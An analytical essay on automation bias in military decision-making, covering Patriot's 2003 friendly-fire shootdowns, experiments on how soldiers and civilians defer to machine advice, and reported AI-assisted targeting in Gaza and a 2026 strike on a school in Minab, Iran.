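Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by how it flies and whether it answers an identification signal. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system can't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

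Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot operates in lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft. Distribution shift can therefore affect hand-written rules too, when people use them in conditions their designers did not have in mind.

The Army had an early warning of this in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers at first directed the batteries' fire with no role for the soldiers, and the batteries reacted to targets that did not exist. Units then switched to a manual mode. But Hawley recalls that the Army came out of the war too confident in automatic operation. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, without effect.

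On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. Both airmen died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that several safeguards had failed together:

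- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered many types from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about. A reply on the encrypted channel would have prevented the classification.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used.
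- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and had a poor picture of the airspace.

The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had prepared them for generic threats more than for false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. The difference matters because a minute was long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it saw, but in ten seconds the crew could do little more than accept or reject the computer's classification.

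Holding fire would also have been risky. If the object had been a real missile, it could have destroyed the crew's radar and perhaps killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The over-reliance lay mostly in those procedures and in the training, which the crew had no part in designing.

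### A second look that failed

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check before the system fired again. Hawley explains that they kept it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April this arrangement failed near Karbala in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

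Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

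The two versions suggest different remedies. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot, and the controls needed to separate "get ready" from "fire". If Central Command is right, people did decide to shoot, based on three opinions that weren't independent. Both problems may have been present. In either case, the human check that commanders had added did not stop the shot.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

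The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the campaign and called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

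If Patriot had judged each of those sorties once, two mistakes would be an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. The real rate per judgement was probably even lower, since the board put the number of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. Yet two of the 11 engagements by US crews, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The missile-launcher detector had the same problem, at a less extreme ratio.

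The board blamed three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be left largely on its own. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews who had learned to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

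Hawley puts more of the blame on how the Army prepared its people. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. After 1991, the Army cut training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

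The evidence that training was poor is strong, but the evidence on how much better training alone would have achieved is weaker. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to so low a standard. However, the British inquiry found that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado, whatever the Patriot crew's training. Hawley had predicted trouble for a decade and may see the incidents as confirmation, though the paper dates from 1992 and so was not written in hindsight.

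### Two ways of dividing control

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems can do much the same things, so the comparison is mainly about how each service chose to use them.

| | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | The crew can switch on separate rules for separate tasks, such as querying transponders in one area | One mode identifies tracks automatically |
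| Help with firing | The system flags threats, and the crew fires | The system ranks threats, and the crew fires |
| Automatic firing | The system fires at threats that meet set criteria unless someone stops it | The same |
| Practice | Several sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default |

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and conclude that neither removes the risk of disaster. The Vincennes case supports this. People made every important decision, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also launched the missile themselves.

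The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it covers only three shootdowns and the two services had different missions. Part of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism towards machines is a 1991 training manual, which may reflect lessons from the Vincennes disaster three years earlier. The manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction, but it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, which would not have protected the Tornado.

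A more practical difference is that Aegis crews can choose more precisely which tasks to automate. They can, for example, automate the removal of weather clutter alone. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it begins.

Hawley does not want people to approve every shot. In a mass missile attack, operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. The right amount of automation for Patriot in 2003 depended on the threat. With nine missiles in 30 days, operators had more time to check than the system's designers had planned for.

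### What the Army changed

The quickest fix came from the Air Force. After the F/A-18 incident, it barred the Army's Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. This made another mistaken engagement less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to ask for approval. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm that time, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition. It was still in place in 2017.

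The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. New software addressed many of the faults. The Army no longer thought two people in a van could manage the fight, so a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post would give a larger team a wider view.

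Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in an operational test of the new software and command post. Hawley had watched the unit train for the test in 2005 and 2006 and complete its scheduled sessions without reaching the required skill. The test therefore showed that the changes did not work with the training the Army was providing, but not how well they would work with a properly trained crew. The Army's evaluators agreed that the upgraded system required more of operators than the training standard did.

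Ten years later, Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Training had new content but was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley gives no error rates, so crews may have improved without reaching an acceptable standard.

### From written rules to learned systems

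The findings about people probably carry over to machine-learning systems. Boredom, lack of time, a misleading display and an order to trust the machine would affect an operator in much the same way whether the classification came from written rules or a neural network. The arithmetic of rare targets also applies to both. Experiments on trust are a more direct test of the psychological findings than three disasters are.

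The methods used to fix Patriot carry over less well to neural networks. The British inquiry could check Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, find that a descending Tornado met them, and recommend tighter ones. An engineer could in principle have made the same check before the war. A neural network has no such list of criteria, so its developers would have to retrain it on more examples of descending aircraft and then test whether the change had caused new errors elsewhere.

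Teaching crews to question a learned system is also harder. A Patriot operator who doubts a classification can compare the object's speed, height and transponder reply with what a missile should show. A learned system may give the operator only a label and a confidence figure, and that figure can be as misleading as the one from the Air Force's target recogniser.

Hawley argues that crews should build up trust gradually, by learning from experience where a system is reliable and where it needs scrutiny. This takes time and depends on the system's weaknesses staying the same. Retraining a machine-learning system can change its weaknesses, so a crew that knows when to doubt one version may misjudge when to doubt the next.

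## Do soldiers defer too readily to machine advice?

Soldiers sometimes defer too readily to machines, but the experiments so far do not show that they usually do. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as civilians of the same age. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than from a human intelligence officer. But civilians who could not check a machine's advice followed it most of the time, even when it was random. None of these experiments put soldiers in the position of the Patriot crews, who had a minute or less to decide and had learned in training to trust the system.

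### A little knowledge of AI

In 2022 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants compared each picture with a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

After a participant answered, an adviser usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested for these conditions or still being tested. In fact, they decided at random whether its advice was right.

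*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those with the strongest background in it. The researchers compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have just begun to learn a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

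If the curve also describes how individuals change as they learn, a short introduction to AI, such as the Army's eight-hour Maven course, could make soldiers more likely to over-rely on it. But the survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course. It also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its quiz questions about AI correctly.

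### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted automation bias only in the five easier rounds, because a feature could be completely hidden in the harder ones, so participants could not check the advice against the guide.

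| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change the answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of percentages for wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The lower ones are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. The higher ones come from a regression that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. They give a better idea of what happens when the software is wrong. About one cadet in twelve changed their answer to match the software's, compared with nearly one civilian in five.

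The last row is harder to interpret because its count of 229 for cadets probably includes cases where they already had the right answer and, since the AI agreed, had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues attribute the row to algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept correct advice. But the advice was correct in roughly half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258, so their reading would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine correct recommendations out of ten.

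The practice scores allow a rough adjustment. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and civilians 52%. If both groups began the easier rounds with the same accuracy as in practice, cadets would have needed correcting about 59 times and refused about 30 of those corrections, or half. Civilians would have needed correcting about 382 times and refused about 304, or four in five. On this estimate, cadets were better at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. The practice rounds had no time limit, so this is only an estimate, but it makes the reported tie doubtful.

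A cadet who rejected correct advice had not necessarily judged badly. The AI was right only about half the time, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done well to ignore it. Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was, and they could not easily have worked it out.

The civilians may also have followed more wrong advice simply because they were guessing. They scored 52% in practice, barely better than a coin toss, and a person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. However, the cadets' advantage remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores. Knowledge of AI and stated trust in it did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The difference between the groups could come from military training, the kind of people West Point admits or how seriously cadets took the task, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it was training.

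The study is limited evidence about war for several reasons. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they earned a small course bonus for taking part. They worked at a screen without danger or fatigue, and most were years away from any job in which they might approve a strike.

Skitka's students often overlooked events that their aid did not flag. The West Point study also could not test whether cadets would do the same, because the cadets always gave an answer before any advice appeared.

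### Following a machine that guesses

People deferred far more in an experiment on simulated drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images in a row, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each image marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

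The robot's advice was random and came with a warning that it could be wrong. When it contradicted their initial identification, participants in the laboratory changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and those in a larger online experiment did so 67.3% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41.3% online, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

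Participants would have had difficulty noticing that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have been expected to, since it disagreed with them half the time. A participant who was right in two-thirds of the twelve rounds should expect even a perfect robot to disagree in four. This one disagreed in six, and the participants never learned who had been right. The online group also rated the robot as more capable than themselves (3.8 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale). Changing their answers was reasonable given that belief, but they were mistaken to hold it without evidence.

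The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that spoke and gestured, and in 65% of those with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box. Removing a friendly face or voice from military software would therefore probably do little to prevent over-reliance.

The participants were students and members of the public, and the task tested memory more than target recognition. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it did not resemble real military procedure. Still, officers sometimes have to judge a target from evidence they can no longer see, or have never seen.

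A Wharton School study, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found similar deference to a chatbot. People answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the AI followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. The percentages cover only questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, so they may overstate how often the average person would defer.

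Time pressure seems to make people more likely to follow faulty advice. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that a user would follow a faulty answer instead of overriding it. The probability rises by less than that. For example, a user who would otherwise follow the faulty answer in two cases out of three has odds of 2 to 1. Tripling them gives 6 to 1, or six cases out of seven.

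But Shaw and Nave also found that an accurate AI prevented much of the drop in scores that time pressure caused. Time pressure therefore increases both the benefit of a reliable system and the harm from an unreliable one, and a commander in a hurry may not have time to find out which kind it is.

### Personnel who preferred a human source

The largest experiment with military personnel found no sign of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

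Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that legal and ethical scholars have been too quick to assume that officers will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny. He cites research from other fields suggesting that people become less willing to rely on machines as the stakes rise. The Israeli results support him, though he cautions that they come from a single study with clear limitations.

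Participants in the comparison preferred a human source, but people with that preference can still approve a machine's recommendations carelessly. As an invented example, suppose officers approve 90% of recommendations from a human and 80% of identical ones from software, when only 70% deserve approval. They are more sceptical of the software but still approve too many of its strikes. To detect automation bias directly, an experiment has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many people approve them.

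In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to protect a patrol with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The cadets were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those vision software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

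Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves. The result is reassuring about wrong labels, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Ignoring the labels may also have led to mistakes. In one set of clips, cadets made far fewer correct decisions when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, cadets who saw the clearer footage were right about 93% of the time with the rifle and only about 29% with the camera, which means they often shot a person who posed no threat. A correct label could have prevented many of those shots, but the labels had no detectable effect.

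In October 2023, Lushenko asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer rated nine combinations of features, such as the system's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it.

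These preferences are sensible, but they depend on facts that a real user may not have. Lushenko's officers read how precise each system was, while an officer in the field has to infer it from experience or rely on the supplier's claims. Stated trust can also differ from behaviour, as it did for Skitka's students.

The same caution applies to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas. People who received advice from a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality. None said they had followed the advice blindly, but few people would say that about themselves even if it were true.

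Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a British and American trial in October 2025. Researchers first measured how participants set priorities in a disaster with many casualties. They then showed participants the decisions of a supposed lead medic, actually an AI set up either to share their priorities or to differ from them, and asked whether they would delegate decisions to this medic. Participants learned that it was an AI only afterwards. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the trial can measure willingness to delegate but not whether delegating was wise. If people do prefer an adviser that thinks as they do, they may trust it most when it makes the same mistakes they would.

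### Why the results differ

These experiments may disagree largely because the advice was easier to check in some than in others. The Australian cadets could see the evidence in the same picture as the label, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. In the drone experiment, the symbol had disappeared, so participants had to rely on memory, and those who were less sure of it were more likely to change their answer after a disagreement. Initial confidence was about 66 out of 100 among those who kept their answer, compared with 49 among those who changed it.

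People with access to the evidence don't always use it, though. Skitka's students had reliable instruments but still followed most of the wrong prompts. They were monitoring several things at once, so checking a prompt took their attention away from something else. The Vincennes crew had a similar problem with the small altitude read-out. People may be less likely to check a machine's advice when checking takes more than a glance.

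If this explanation is right, a targeting officer's behaviour depends heavily on what the screen shows. An officer who sees the original video beside the label is like the Australian cadets. One who sees only a name, a confidence figure and a recommended weapon is closer to the people in the drone experiment. None of the experiments discussed here compared the two displays with the same officers and targets, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

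There is also little evidence on combat stress, although researchers have studied fatigue. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, people searched for undersea threats with automatic cues. Their reliance on the cues was reasonably well calibrated whether or not they were tired. The cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, but detection with the cues did not get worse with fatigue. But tired participants were more confident in their false alarms, which could make these errors harder to correct.

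### Why more reliable aids can produce more bias

Lyell and Coiera found that a consistently accurate aid produces more automation bias than an erratic one. This makes sense from the user's point of view, because checking takes time and rarely catches an error when the aid is nearly always right. Users who sometimes see an aid fail have more reason to keep checking it.

Suppose one aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its user checks half of its recommendations and catches 10 of its 20 errors. Another aid is right in 98 cases out of 100, so its user stops checking and follows both errors. The second user shows more automation bias, following every wrong recommendation rather than half, but acts on only two errors rather than ten. It would therefore be a mistake to replace the better aid with the worse one to keep people alert.

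Not checking the better aid becomes dangerous when it is used in conditions it was not trained for. If its accuracy drops to 80%, a user who still does not check will act on 20 errors in every 100 recommendations. The user of the worse aid will act on half as many, even though the two aids are now equally accurate.

The finding concerns how steady a system's accuracy is, as well as its average. Making failures easier to notice, or exposing users to them in training, might therefore make a system safer without making it less accurate. Given these numbers, the rate of automation bias is also a poor way to choose between systems. A buyer needs to know how many wrong decisions the person and the machine make together, both in normal conditions and after conditions change.

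### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Independent verification is the best-supported remedy for over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's output and check it themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making users think before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced over-reliance, although the task was planning healthy meals.

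Having people decide before they see the machine's advice may not be enough by itself. Participants in the drone experiment had already committed to an answer before they got the robot's, and most still changed it when the two differed. In the Wharton experiment, the advice was optional, and people who asked for it followed most of the wrong answers. Both groups either lacked good evidence of their own to weigh against the machine's answer or did not look for it.

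For a targeting cell, this suggests giving one analyst the original imagery without the software's box or label, and recording what that analyst sees before anyone compares it with the software's result. A second analyst who starts from the label would be a weaker check, for the same reason that the Patriot operators' agreement with one another was weak evidence. Fully independent review is slow, and no staff could do it for every image the software searches, but it may be practical for the much smaller number of targets that reach a commander.

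Telling people how well a system has performed can help those who know how to use the information. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Comparable civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets gave similar weight to human and AI advisers, so they seem to have responded to the evidence of quality.

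Their caution was sensible but did not help them in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. A statement about reliability is useful only if it is true under current conditions. A user who based their trust in the Air Force's target recogniser on its confidence figure would have relied on it far too much.

The choice of error rate also matters. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had people look for mines in sonar images with an aid that raised either fewer or more false alarms. They told one group about the change and left the other to discover it. Designers often accept many false alarms to avoid missing a mine, but the researchers warn that false alarms can reduce operators' trust in the aid and reliance on it. An operator who knows that most alarms will be false, and why, has a reason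 to keep checking them. For rare targets, the most useful figure is the share of alarms that are correct in the area being searched.

Practice with failures is promising, but the evidence is less direct. Lyell and Coiera's result suggests that users stay more alert if they have seen an aid go wrong. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and gave them feedback. This improved results overall, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. The 2010 review of automation also found that experience alone does not remove complacency.

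None of the military experiments trained soldiers on deliberate failures and tested them afterwards, so they do not show whether better practice would work. A unit could try this by inserting wrong recommendations into exercises without warning, then testing the same people later on different errors. The later errors should be different because soldiers might learn to spot only the planted ones, much as an image recogniser can learn only the cases in its training set.

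Warnings alone are unlikely to be enough, because a general warning gives people a reason to check advice but does not identify which recommendation is wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) argues that human experts who express uncertainty or admit they do not know something prompt people to question their advice. But people in the drone experiment followed the robot even though it said it was fallible. The Australian cadets had a similar warning and were able to ignore wrong labels, perhaps because they could also see what the labels referred to.

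Explanations have the most mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between software and human sources, and the researchers report that people evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully as a result. But Kahn and colleagues, summarising earlier research, warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A simplistic explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and a busy officer may accept a complicated explanation without working through it.

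Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, 80 sound and 20 mistaken, and officers approve 60% of each kind, or 48 sound strikes and 12 mistaken ones. If explanations only make the software more persuasive, approval might rise to 80% for both kinds, giving 64 sound strikes and 16 mistaken ones. If explanations help officers judge, they might instead approve 64 sound strikes and only 4 mistaken ones. Officers would approve more of the software's strikes in either case, so researchers could not tell which had happened from a smaller gap in approval rates between software and human sources. An experiment would have to attach explanations to both sound and mistaken recommendations and count the approvals of each separately.

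## What part did AI advice play in mistakes in Gaza and the Iran war?

AI advice appears to have contributed to serious mistakes in both wars. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the army let staff approve strikes with very little checking on people whom a machine-learning system had marked as militants, although it knew that about one in ten of them was marked in error. In Iran, on the first day of the war, US missiles hit a school that an old intelligence record had listed as a military site, and some staff had reportedly expected their software to notice the mistake. That spring, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and US troops were getting ready to board it before anyone checked.

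Most of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to journalists. The cases also became public because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often AI advice causes or prevents mistakes in war.

### What Lavender and the Gospel reportedly did

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call ran an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. It focused on Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Fortune (2024) reports the officers' claim that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and notes that the officers are unnamed and their claims unverified.

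Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, a third, Where's Daddy?, watches the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. If Lavender marks the wrong man, Where's Daddy? will track him as reliably as it would a militant.

Abraham's sources described Lavender as learning from data on known militants and then looking for people who resembled them. One source said the training examples included civil defence workers. If so, the system learned from wrong labels and would tend to mark other civil defence workers as militants. A test that used the same labels would count those results as correct.

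The investigation also took examples of useful cues from *The Human-Machine Team*, a book whose pseudonymous author turned out to head a secret Israeli intelligence unit. They included being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The book describes cues such a system could use, and Lavender may not have used them. But they show how distribution shift could arise in Gaza, because people who have fled a bombed neighbourhood also change addresses and lose their phones.

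### What a 10% error rate means

The officers knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases, according to Abraham's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Some of the people Lavender marked had only a loose connection to militant groups, and others had none.

The 10% figure must be a share of the people marked, or 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the list. Gaza had roughly half a million adult men, most of them not militants. If the system had wrongly marked 10% of the innocent men, it would have produced more than 40,000 false names, more than the whole list.

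That average depends on where commanders set the cutoff score. The numbers below are invented, apart from the total of 37,000 and the 10% error rate in the third row.

| Cutoff score | People above it | Errors | Share of errors | Share of errors among the people just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | – |
| 80 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% | 9% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 60,000 | 10,900 | 18% | 31% |

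Every row uses the same model. A commander who lowers the cutoff to get more targets also gets a list with a larger share of errors, and the people just above the new cutoff are the most likely to be misidentified. An officer who has heard that the system is 90% accurate would be too confident that any one of them was identified correctly.

Later reporting by the Washington Post emphasized the thresholds commanders chose more than the software. For example, the Post reported that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but lowered this to one at the start of the war.

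The army also set a threshold for how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said it allowed up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant and usually attacked marked men at night in their homes. Suppose 100 such strikes each kill five bystanders, and ten of the targets are errors. The strikes kill 510 people who were not militants. Software that made no targeting errors would prevent ten strikes and save 60 of those people, while an order that halved the number of bystanders killed would save 250.

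### Who failed in Gaza?

Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why it had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that humans often served as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was male.

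Such a check catches an error only if the person wrongly marked is a woman. If ten of 100 marked people are not militants and two of those ten are women, the officer removes the two women and approves the eight men.

On this account, the officers relied on Lavender far more than its accuracy justified, but that does not necessarily mean they overestimated its accuracy. Their commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning about automation bias. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* preferred intelligence from humans, but someone who distrusts software in an experiment may still follow its list on duty when commanders have approved it.

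The Israeli military disputes the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Part of this denial is consistent with the officers' accounts, because the military was stating what analysts must do and the officers were recalling what they did. The claim that no software makes such predictions is harder to accept. The Guardian also reported that, in a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, an officer from Israel's signals-intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that starts from known militants and finds similar people. But the talk concerned an operation in 2021, so it does not prove how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

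Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed several Israeli targeting tools and considered Lavender's ratings risky. Its evidence included data on Gaza residents that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, though it also relied on press reports. It is therefore well established that Israel has software that helps it choose targets. But the 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews still depend on Abraham's sources, and outsiders have no records to check them against.

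### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the Maven Smart System contributed by combining intelligence, suggesting targets and weapons, and using Anthropic's language model Claude to rank the targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

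Maven generated hundreds of sets of strike coordinates that day. Since US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, some of the targets must have come from elsewhere, probably from plans drawn up before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped personnel get through vast amounts of information while humans made the final decisions.

A draft justification saves a military lawyer time, but it is based on whatever the target file contains. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the draft's legal reasoning can be correct and its conclusion still wrong. A lawyer who checks only the reasoning would not find the error.

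### The school in Minab

One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Military Times reported at first that one Tomahawk cruise missile had struck it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation, puts the number at two.

Counts of the dead also differ. In March, UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths. The figure of 123 in accounts of the Pentagon investigation covers only children, so it may be consistent with either total.

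The school had once been inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own entrances, a playground and a website, and its sports markings were visible from above.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an American intelligence analyst identified changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Seven years later, Maven recommended it as a target, according to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's report, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*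 (2026).

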